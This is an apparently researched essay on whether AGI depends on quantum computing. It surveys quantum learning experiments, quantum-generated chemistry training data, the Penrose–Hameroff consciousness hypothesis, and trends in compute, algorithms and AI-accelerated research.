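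An AI system produced the proof. Turturean, who works at the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the software in which instances of a non-public Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas and tested them. The instances produced a complete proof on the third day. Its exponent was 22, compared with 7 in the final version. One reason for caution is that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew an earlier 19-page proof, which Aaronson had welcomed in 2019 in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

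The new proof has been checked much more rigorously. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, accepted both the main theorem and the version stated in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms comes from their 2014 paper. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Aaronson doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* noted when the proof was announced that it had not yet gone through ordinary peer review.

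Four days after the announcement, two groups of specialists published their own accounts. Blanc and colleagues, who had received the proof from Turturean's company but were not paid by it, simplified the argument and obtained weaker exponents. Huffstutler and colleagues had spent four months on a different approach with the help of ChatGPT and lacked one ingredient. They took a special case of Turturean's inequality, reproved it from scratch, and derived the conjecture in a few pages.

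## Quantum data and indirect help to AI

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum from the start, and they could most plausibly make a modest contribution to AI there. Researchers could use a quantum computer to study or simulate molecules and materials, then train classical models on the results to predict how these substances behave.

### Learning from quantum experiments

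*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) compares two ways of studying an unknown quantum state. In a conventional experiment, researchers measure each copy of the state separately and keep only the classical results. In a quantum-enhanced experiment, they store copies in a quantum memory and measure them together.

In the main test, each copy is an n-qubit state in which one hidden Pauli operator, P, has an average of 0.95 or −0.95. All the others, apart from the identity, average zero. The researchers announce two Pauli operators only after the measurements are over, and the learner has to say which one is P. The learner therefore can't choose measurements to suit the question.

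This is very hard with one copy at a time, because measuring a qubit along one axis destroys the information about the other axes. At most 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ Pauli operators can have definite values at once, so a randomly chosen measurement has only about one chance in 2ⁿ of revealing anything about P, or about one in a million for 20 qubits.

Measuring two copies together avoids the conflict. X and Z are incompatible on one qubit, but "X on both copies" is compatible with "Z on both copies", because reversing their order produces two minus signs that cancel. The same is true of every pair of Pauli operators, so one joint measurement gives a value of +1 or −1 for each of them. Over many pairs of copies, each operator's values average to the square of its average in a single copy, which is about 0.90 for P and zero for the others. P therefore gives +1 about 95% of the time, and the other operator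 gives +1 half the time. Ten pairs of copies are usually enough to tell them apart, however many qubits the state has.

Huang and colleagues prove that the conventional approach needs on the order of 2ⁿ experiments, even with unlimited classical computing. *Exponential separations between learning with and without quantum memory* (2021) proves a similar gap for learners whose quantum memory grows only in proportion to n.

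They then ran the test on Google's Sycamore processor, with up to 20 qubits for the state and 20 for the memory. A classical neural network, trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits, interpreted the measurements. With 10 or more qubits, the team's conventional method could not reach 70% accuracy in 5,000 experiments. That method was simpler than the best one known, which needed circuits too large for the processor, but the quantum-enhanced version also needed far fewer experiments than the theoretical minimum for any conventional method.

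Noise weakens this advantage but does not necessarily remove it. If errors leave 90% of the signal for each pair of qubits, about 12% remains across twenty pairs. The learner then needs a few hundred pairs of copies instead of ten, still far fewer than a million. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) analyses this case and proves that a noisy quantum device can keep an advantage over ideal conventional experiments.

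The bigger limitation is that the team prepared the unknown states inside the processor. In a real application, a sensor would have to pass a quantum state from the outside world into the memory without measuring it, and suitable sensors don't exist yet.

### Why text, images and code are different

The gap exists because measuring a quantum state destroys information and nobody can copy an unknown state. By contrast, a computer can read a text file without changing it, and a second copy adds no information. A programmer who encodes a sentence as a quantum state already knows the sentence and can prepare the state as often as necessary. The memory advantage that Zhao and colleagues proved for ordinary data arises instead because their classical learner is not allowed enough memory to store the dataset.

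Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, make the strongest case for quantum data. They argue that, with a limited number of samples, some aspects of the physical world are invisible without a quantum computer. Their examples include searches for dark matter and detectors at future particle colliders. Neven leads Google's quantum AI laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have an interest in the field's success, but the theorem their argument rests on is sound. This use of quantum data could lead to new knowledge of physics, though, rather than a better way to learn the skills that people acquire from speech, text and images.

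### From a simulated molecule to a product

A quantum computer could also help AI indirectly, by producing training data:

1. The quantum computer calculates the energies of a small number of arrangements of atoms.
2. Researchers use those energies to train a classical model.
3. The model evaluates millions of other arrangements and identifies promising materials.
4. Chemists make and test the best candidates, and a manufacturer uses one in a catalyst, battery or chip.

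The classical model is necessary because quantum computers are too slow to do the third step. *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Do, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent simulation on quantum hardware that covered 500 time steps. Useful simulations can need millions or billions of energy calculations.

In one study, researchers started with a classical neural network that predicts energies from the positions of atoms, trained on data from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method in chemistry. They fine-tuned it on just 26 energies from calculations that used a quantum computer: 14 for water in HKUST-1 (a porous material containing copper), 3 for a chemical reaction, and 9 for carbon monoxide moving across a metal nanoparticle. They mixed in some of the original training data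 so that the network would not forget what it had learned.

| Prediction | Before | After | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat released when water binds at the main site in HKUST-1 (kJ/mol) | 28.8 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Energy barrier for the reaction inside a carbon nanotube (kcal/mol) | 40.4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Energy of that reaction's product (kcal/mol) | 18.5 | 23.4 | 11.2 |
| Site that carbon monoxide prefers on the nanoparticle | Between two atoms | On top of one atom | On top, on a pure iridium surface |

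The error for water fell from 19.2 to 0.7 kJ/mol in a calculation that covered about two million positions and orientations of the molecule. The product energy became less accurate, perhaps because the three training examples for that reaction did not include the nanotube.

This is good evidence that a few accurate energies can improve a large classical model, but the quantum computer contributed very little. The energies come from *Quantum computing for accurate large-scale electronic-structure calculations* (Do, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026), which used a 144-qubit processor in Osaka. For water, the quantum part of the calculation covered two electrons in two orbitals, which have only four possible arrangements if the electrons have opposite spins. The other two systems had four electrons in four orbitals, with at most 36 arrangements once the number of electrons with each spin is fixed.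 The processor only sampled which arrangements to include, and classical programs did the rest. A laptop could include all 36, so these results would not have needed a quantum computer.

A quantum neural network could also be part of the predictive model itself. In *Quantum machine learning interatomic potential*, Numata, Mizukami and colleagues (2026) inserted a simulated quantum circuit into a classical network that predicts molecular energies. The hybrid network was slightly more accurate than the fully classical one under some conditions, mainly when the classical network had room for improvement.

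### How good the classical alternatives are

Classical AI already predicts molecular energies well. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang et al., 2025) describes Skala, a neural network that supplies the part of density functional theory (DFT) that chemists have to approximate. Skala's average error is 2.8 kcal/mol on a broad benchmark for main-group elements, such as carbon and oxygen. This is lower than the error of leading conventional versions of DFT that require more computation, but still above the 1 kcal/mol that chemists call chemical accuracy. Skala learned from about 400,000 energy differences, all calculated on classical computers, and its accuracy improved as the team added data.

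Quantum computers are more likely to help with molecules whose electrons are strongly correlated, for which classical methods are less reliable. The standard example is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of metal atoms in the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. But *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cluster's lowest energy with classical methods, in the 152-qubit model that researchers use to assess quantum algorithms. The estimated error is about 1 kcal/mol, although it depends on extrapolation.

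They compare this with a recent estimate that a future quantum computer would need 8.6 hours. A stricter classical calculation, without extrapolation, would take about 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer if it ran at full efficiency, which real programs don't achieve. The quantum computer might therefore be faster for this molecule, but a classical computer could also get the answer. Zhai and colleagues suggest using accurate classical calculations like theirs to train machine learning models of the enzyme, which would help AI in the same indirect way without a quantum computer.

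At 8.6 hours per energy, one quantum computer would produce about 1,000 energies a year, so 400,000 would take about 390 years. Most molecules are much easier than the FeMo-cofactor, but quantum data will probably be scarce for a long time. Their best use would be to correct a classical model in the few places where classical data are unreliable, as Do and colleagues attempted.

Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum computers are more clearly necessary for studying dynamics, or how a quantum system changes over time. For example, a fusion researcher may need to know how a fast particle slows down in extremely hot, dense matter, which is very difficult to measure. They also cite Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, which measured how information spreads through a quantum system, and related work on finding the shapes of molecules from magnetic resonance data. *Understanding Google Echoes*,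 an independent analysis, notes that the molecular work used a different algorithm and did not show a quantum advantage in chemistry. The case for quantum data on dynamics is reasonable, but this work doesn't yet establish it for molecules that chemists care about.

### Generative quantum advantage

A generative model learns from examples and produces new ones, as language models do with text. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) define a generative quantum advantage as a quantum computer learning to do this substantially better than any classical computer. They tested the idea on Google processors with two kinds of output.

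The first was strings of bits. A classical computer learned the circuit's angles from examples, and a quantum processor with up to 68 qubits then generated new strings. Learning was efficient because the training examples included both inputs whose output is easy to generate classically and inputs whose output is much harder to generate. As in Kerenidis's proposal, only generating the output is hard for a classical computer.

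The quantum models did better than transformers and decision trees as the circuits grew. But the data came from a quantum circuit of the same design, with angles the researchers had chosen, so only the quantum model had exactly the right structure. Huang and colleagues also say that the circuits they ran are not yet expected to be beyond classical simulation. They base their claim about circuits beyond classical simulation on an earlier Google experiment, which they show is equivalent to a much larger version of their model. The strings have no practical use beyond demonstrating the advantage.

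The second output was more useful. The team trained short quantum circuits to reproduce the effect of much longer ones that simulate a physical system. They learned each short circuit in small blocks and used spare qubits to join them, which avoids most of the poor local minima that trap an optimizer working on the whole circuit. With 20 qubits for the system and 20 spares, the short circuit reproduced the system's behaviour accurately even over long simulated times, though the team had built the system so that a short circuit existed. If short circuits can also simulate natural systems, the method could make quantum simulations faster and so help produce the training data described above.

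Huang and colleagues say that the remaining steps to a useful generative advantage are an open question. They suggest handling ordinary numbers instead of bit strings and finding practical data that suit these models. In *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that it remains very hard to distinguish real quantum advantages from illusory ones.

### How long the indirect route would take

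A better material has to go through several slow steps before it can speed up AI training. The durations below are assumptions for a rough estimate.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Build a quantum computer that provides data classical methods can't | 5 to 10 years |
| Calculate the data and train the classical model | 1 year |
| Make and test the material in a laboratory | 2 to 4 years |
| Prepare it for mass production | 3 to 8 years |
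| Install the new hardware in data centres | 1 to 2 years |

The total is 12 to 25 years, so the first effect on AI training would come between about 2038 and 2051. The lower figure for the first step is optimistic, because Preskill's five-year forecast was for progress in error correction, not a finished machine. Even if that machine existed today, the other steps would take 7 to 15 years.

The effect on AI would probably be modest. If a new chip material reduced the energy needed for each calculation by 10%, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do about 11% more computing. Many of the most promising products of quantum chemistry, such as a better catalyst for making fertilizer, would not affect AI training.

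Training data can reach AI much faster than materials can, because nobody has to manufacture anything. A laboratory could add new quantum energies to a chemistry model's training data within days. That would make AI better at predicting the properties of some molecules, which is valuable for science but a small part of the cognitive work AGI has to do.

### AI that helps build quantum computers

AI can already help quantum computing because it runs on ordinary hardware. An error-corrected quantum computer needs a decoder, the classical program that interprets its error signals. If the decoder is slow, more errors build up while the computer waits.

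Hur compared two neural decoders, one based on a transformer and one on Mamba, a neural network design that needs less computation. They were about equally accurate when speed didn't matter. In simulations that added noise in proportion to each decoder's computation, the transformer could tolerate a physical error rate of about 0.97% before a larger code stopped helping, and Mamba about 1.04%. This 7% improvement depends on the assumed link between computation and noise.

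The test used only small codes, with distances of 3 and 5. The difference could be larger in practical machines, because the transformer's computation grows faster with distance. Going from distance 5 to 25 would multiply the computation by 625 for the transformer and by 25 for Mamba.

AI could also help with calibration, which involves repeatedly measuring how each qubit responds and adjusting its control signals. Spiropulu and Neven write that AI is already useful for designing and building quantum computers, but this general statement doesn't show how much time AI saves. Google's compressed circuits show that machine learning can produce shorter circuits, though the learning method also relied on a quantum computer. AI has also contributed to theory, including the recent proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

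### Which is likely to help the other first

These timescales suggest that strong AI may speed up quantum computing before quantum computing speeds up AI. A neural decoder can be useful as soon as it runs fast enough on a classical chip. Quantum training data help AI only when a quantum computer can produce data that classical methods can't, and better materials take years longer.

If AI halved the time needed to build that quantum computer, the estimate above would fall from 12–25 years to about 10–20. It would fall further if AI also sped up laboratory work and manufacturing. But in that case, AI would be doing a large share of skilled research before the quantum computer contributed anything to AI.

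Better AI would also improve the classical methods that compete with quantum computers. Skala shows that neural networks can make standard chemistry methods more accurate. Hur also studies neural networks that represent quantum states directly on classical computers, including the state of an 8 × 8 grid of interacting spins. Progress in AI could therefore speed up the development of useful quantum computers while reducing the number of problems that need them.

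## Whether general intelligence needs quantum computation

AGI can be built without quantum computers if they only supply training data or speed up materials research. But if general intelligence itself depends on quantum effects, no amount of classical hardware will be enough.

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the 2050s. They claim that AI with access to a quantum computer will have abilities that purely classical AI lacks, and that quantum processes may give rise to consciousness and free will. Either claim could be true without the other, and neither is a claim that AGI needs a quantum computer.

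### Abilities that classical AI lacks

The argument that quantum computing would give AI new abilities starts from physics. Computers store information in arrangements of matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations they can perform. Quantum mechanics allows operations that classical chips can't carry out efficiently. Developers who keep looking for better AI should therefore end up using quantum hardware.

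Spiropulu and Neven's clearest example is factoring. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer only hours. Mathematicians have looked for a fast classical method for about fifty years without success, which suggests that classical AI won't learn to factor large numbers efficiently either.

The most capable AI will plausibly use quantum computers eventually, but the first AGI may not need one. AGI only has to match skilled people, who can't factor 2,048-bit numbers either. Once quantum computers are good enough, an AGI running on classical chips could also use one as a tool, as a human cryptographer would. Spiropulu and Neven don't identify any human ability that classical computers couldn't practically reproduce, and they write that nobody knows yet whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning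 matter in practice.

### Computability and speed

By contrast, Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reject the idea that quantum computers could set off an explosion of machine intelligence through hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. A quantum computer can't do it either, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one by tracking its amplitudes. If the quantum computer could solve the halting problem, so could the simulation.

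Some researchers have hoped to get around this limit because an exact description of even one qubit can take infinitely many digits. Grabowska and Gunia reply that at most n bits of information can be read from n qubits (Holevo's theorem), and that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information.

A classical computer can in principle compute anything a quantum computer can, but the simulation can be far too slow to be practical. A state of 300 qubits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A person with pencil and paper could likewise run a large language model in principle, but if each word took a trillion operations and the person did one per second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. If general intelligence required a computation with a similar gap in speed between quantum and classical machines, AGI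 would in practice need a quantum computer.

Grabowska and Gunia also argue that speeding up existing AI algorithms wouldn't produce general intelligence, because a faster specialized program is still specialized. The history of neural networks is evidence against this. Spiropulu and Neven point out that today's networks are not fundamentally different from the perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957, and that faster hardware and larger datasets have driven most of the progress since then. A big enough increase in speed can therefore lead to new abilities.

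A narrower version of their argument is more convincing. Quantum computers offer exponential speed-ups only for certain problems, and nobody has shown that intelligence depends on those problems. In reinforcement learning, for example, some studies found that quantum methods could speed up an agent's decisions quadratically. But the agent still has to act and observe the result. A robot learning to pour water has to wait for the water to fall, however quickly it decides.

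Grabowska and Gunia add that people are no better than classical computers at tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring. This is only weak evidence that the brain doesn't use quantum computation, because people are much worse than calculators at long division, and that doesn't show that the brain lacks classical computation.

Spiropulu and Neven cite one speed-up that would apply directly to AI training. If a network has about as many weights as training examples, classical training takes about t × n² steps for n examples and t passes through the data. A proposed quantum algorithm for certain wide and deep networks takes about n + t × log n steps. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the classical computer needs about 10²⁵ steps and the quantum computer about 10¹². If loading each example counts as a quantum step, this 10¹³-fold reduction in steps only cancels the 10¹³-fold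 cost disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. The algorithm also needs QRAM, which Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge is an unsolved engineering problem. Even if the algorithm worked, it would make training cheaper but wouldn't necessarily give the network an ability that classical training couldn't.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects classical computers to go much further. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

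His main evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to check in the lifetime of the universe, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, so it doesn't have to search the rest.

Hassabis explained why this might work more generally in a 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He argued that things that last in nature have been through some kind of selection, which leaves a structure that a neural network can learn. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and only stable orbits survived. He allowed for exceptions, such as factoring, where there may be no pattern to learn, and chaotic systems. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) made the weaker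 suggestion that classical systems might be able to simulate or learn most natural systems.

Spiropulu and Neven call an argument similar to Hassabis's only partly correct, though they do not name him. They accept that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's lowest-energy state, but consider those methods insufficient for modelling how quantum systems change over time. Both situations can occur in the same protein: AlphaFold can predict its folded shape, but the spins of its atomic nuclei interact in complex quantum ways even at room temperature. Evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably, so their shapes have a pattern to learn, but there is no obvious reason why it would have made the motion of the spins easy to predict.

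The discrete-logarithm task described earlier is a more formal counterexample, because the quantum computer that labels the examples is a physical system. Hassabis could exclude man-made machines from "nature", but this wouldn't exclude the quantum dynamics of molecules.

AGI requires only a much weaker form of the conjecture, that classical systems can learn the patterns people can learn. Hassabis's argument about selection is strongest here because evolution shaped the human brain. The weaker form could still be false if the brain relies on quantum computation. Hassabis bets that it mostly doesn't, because researchers working with the physicist Roger Penrose have looked for a quantum mechanism and, as far as Hassabis knows, found nothing convincing.

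### Penrose, Hameroff and consciousness

Penrose proposed in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* that consciousness depends on quantum processes. His argument begins with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of rules that covers basic arithmetic, a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human understanding must involve something that no computer program can reproduce. The usual objection is that the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure of this for their own reasoning, which often contains contradictions.

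Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in a future theory of quantum gravity. He suggested that gravity makes superpositions collapse, and that these collapses produce moments of consciousness. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed that this happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons.

If Penrose is right, a quantum computer wouldn't be enough for human-like understanding either, because a classical program can simulate it, however slowly. His argument therefore counts against AGI on any existing type of computer.

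In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues developed the version of the theory that Spiropulu and Neven rely on. They removed gravity from the theory, partly because early experiments had failed to detect the collapse that gravity was supposed to cause. They propose that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms. This version uses only standard quantum mechanics, so it no longer requires the brain to do anything that a computer can't simulate.

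The theory also separates consciousness from intelligence. Under it, even three qubits can have a very simple experience, though nobody would call them intelligent. Neven and colleagues conclude that classical machines "have become intelligent but may never become conscious". Even if they are right, classical AGI would be possible, because AGI is defined by what a system can do.

Their argument about free will comes closer to linking consciousness with behaviour. Animals tend to enjoy things that help them survive, such as eating. Neven and colleagues argue that evolution would not favour this match if behaviour were predetermined, since feelings would make no difference. But if a pleasant feeling is itself a brain process that makes an animal repeat what it just did, evolution can favour it even in a completely deterministic brain.

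### How long quantum states could last in the brain

The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet, so its surroundings should destroy delicate quantum states almost immediately. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long such states would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. Collisions with other ions and water molecules would reveal where they were, much as a measurement does, and Tegmark calculated that this would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical disturbance moving along a microtubule, he estimated about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

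Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In the Penrose–Hameroff proposal, each protein is in a superposition of two very similar shapes. These are much closer together than the states in Tegmark's calculation, so the surroundings destroy the superposition more slowly. With this and other corrections, they calculated that it would last 10 to 100 microseconds. They then argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could extend this to 10 to 100 milliseconds, which would be long enough to matter for thought.

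The correction to the model is reasonable, but 100 microseconds is still only a tenth of the time needed for even the fastest of those brain processes. Closing that gap depends on shielding that they proposed but did not measure in a living brain. For comparison, Grabowska and Gunia report that the qubits in IBM's Falcon processor, which runs close to absolute zero, kept their quantum states for about 120 microseconds.

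### The xenon experiments

The most interesting experimental evidence involves xenon, an anaesthetic gas. In a 2018 study that Neven and colleagues describe, researchers gave each of four xenon isotopes to 20 mice and measured the dose at which the mice could no longer turn themselves upright. The isotopes have the same electrons and almost the same mass, so they should behave almost identically. But the two with nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes a nucleus act like a tiny magnet, were about 30% less potent. Neven and colleagues suggest that the spins might become part of superpositions in the brain and partly counteract the anaesthetic.

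They think the result needs replication and planned to test xenon on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Spiropulu and Neven report that early, unpublished data also show differences between isotopes. Even a confirmed effect would not necessarily mean that the brain uses spin to compute. Nuclear spins can influence the speed of some chemical reactions, and researchers have proposed that xenon works partly in this way.

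A more direct test would connect two qubits through a piece of biological tissue, with no other link between them. If the qubits became entangled, the tissue must have carried quantum information. Neven and colleagues propose linking a whole human brain to a quantum processor as the decisive test, but the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* says this is currently impossible. It also reports that Christof Koch, one of Neven's co-authors, is sceptical that a warm, wet brain is a good place for subtle quantum effects.

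### If the brain did use quantum effects

The consequences for quantum neural networks would depend on what the effects did. Transistors also rely on quantum physics, but they compute with ordinary bits. If nuclear spins only changed how easily a neuron fires, a classical model of the brain could represent that influence with one more adjustable number.

If neurons performed quantum computations, simulating a brain in detail might require a quantum computer, but AGI would not necessarily need one, because a classical system might get the same results in another way. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating how it folds. A quantum computer would be necessary only if the brain used quantum effects for a task that would take every classical method too long.

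Even then, the right quantum program might not be a quantum neural network. There is no evidence that the brain works like a gate circuit whose angles a separate classical computer adjusts. Neven and colleagues haven't settled on which part of the brain would act as its qubits. Candidates include nuclear spins, vibrations in microtubules and ring-shaped groups of atoms. Until somebody finds out, designers can't learn from the brain which gates to use or how to avoid barren plateaus.

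A discovery of this kind would still be the best possible news for research on quantum neural networks. It would show that a quantum system can learn useful things from ordinary experience, and researchers might be able to copy how it does so. However, once they understood the physics, they might prefer to simulate the brain's process directly, calculating the gates from the equations instead of training their angles on data.

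## Whether progress towards AGI waits for quantum neural networks

Even if general intelligence doesn't depend on quantum physics, AGI would have to wait for quantum neural networks if progress in classical AI stalled and only they could restart it. To look for signs of this, we can list the inputs that have improved AI in recent years and check which are running short.

### Training compute

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI. Developers ran more chips at once, trained for longer and switched to better chips.

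Better chips account for the smaller part of the growth in training compute. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so four years of chip improvement roughly match one year of that growth. Most of the rest came from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

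Quantum computers can't add much to this supply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they perform about 10¹³ times fewer operations per dollar than GPUs. If the quantum figure improved tenfold every year and GPUs kept improving by 49% a year, quantum computers would take about 16 years to catch up. A quantum algorithm that needs fewer operations could be worth using sooner, but it would still have to read the training data. *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check* (Gent, 2023) reports that Matthias Troyer, who led Microsoft's quantum computing work, expected even future quantum computers to move ordinary data in and out thousands or millions of times more slowly than classical ones. He therefore considered data-intensive machine learning almost certainly out of their reach for the foreseeable future.

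### Algorithms and data

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reach each level with the least compute. An earlier study, mostly of older models, found a fall of about 3 times a year. The estimates differ so much partly because many developers don't publish how much compute they use.

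Some of this progress comes from designs whose advantage grows with scale. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to reach the same quality at 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A bold extrapolation to 10²³ operations gives a total reduction in computing of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

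This is an encouraging precedent for quantum computing, because quantum speed-ups also grow with the size of the problem. But the Transformer was already ahead at 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can do in about half a second, so anyone with a computer could have noticed the advantage and tested it at larger scales. Grover's search becomes faster than classical search only above about 10²⁶ options, so developers can't see its advantage on small problems first and then scale up.

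Better data may matter even more than better designs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a large effect. The main ones he names are reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check and an extra training stage between general training and final tuning, both of which depend on good datasets.

Models can also produce data for other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Quantum computers could produce new data about molecules and materials, but developers mainly want worked examples of tasks such as programming and office work, and quantum circuits have no special way to produce those examples.

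### Reinforcement learning and judgment

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

The method works best when a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by how long their tasks take people. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these tests. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were weaker at tasks that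 needed judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That month, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

Poor judgment looks like the most serious of these bottlenecks, but a quantum neural network would face it too, because its training also minimizes a loss function. If researchers can't score a research plan reliably, they can't write that function for a classical or a quantum network.

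Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has his own list of what AI still lacks, which includes learning continuously from experience, better memory and more reliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Quantum oracle sketching has a proven memory advantage, but more compact storage wouldn't fix an assistant that loses track of a long conversation. A million words take up only a few megabytes, and the assistant's trouble is in finding and connecting the relevant details. There is also no evidence that quantum networks are better at continuous learning or reliable reasoning.

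### AI that speeds up AI research

AI is the newest input to AI progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

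Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR's wider range for the speed-up, which allows for more sources of error, is 1.3 to 3. The figures apply to tasks that are easy to measure. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

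METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this conclusion but notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Other researchers expect limits. Phil Trammell argues in a report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. A quantum neural network doesn't solve this organizational problem.

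### What the laboratories plan

No frontier AI laboratory appears to have published a plan for AGI that depends on quantum hardware. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's next big target is an AI system that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028. At Anthropic, work sped up because language models help the staff.

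Google is the most informative case because it develops both kinds of computer, so its AI researchers would be better placed than anyone to know if they needed a quantum computer to reach AGI. It has funded a quantum AI laboratory for years, and Spiropulu and Neven expect the two technologies to merge. Yet the gaps Hassabis lists concern learning, memory and reasoning, and he expects AGI within about three years.

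Companies that sell quantum computers are more hopeful. According to NDTV Profit's *IBM CEO's 2029 Prediction*, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, named quantum machine learning as one of four areas where quantum computers could have a significant advantage, and said practical results were possible by 2029. The others were chemistry and materials, optimization, and the equations that engineers use. He didn't claim that AI progress depends on any of them.

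### Comparing the dates

The main forecasts of AGI use different definitions. Hassabis means AI with roughly human-level abilities. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question on when a system will pass a short list of tests of "weakly general" AI, and another that adds harder tests, including assembling a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

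Forecasts of quantum computing also concern different milestones. Krishna meant the first practical applications. In 2023 Oskar Painter, who led quantum hardware at Amazon Web Services, estimated that a fault-tolerant computer able to run billions of gates on thousands of qubits was "at least a decade out", as Gent reports. In about 2019, Preskill called 30 years "not an unrealistic timescale" for general applications, as quoted in Jaime Sevilla's preliminary report *Quantum Computing*.

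| Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | August 2028 |
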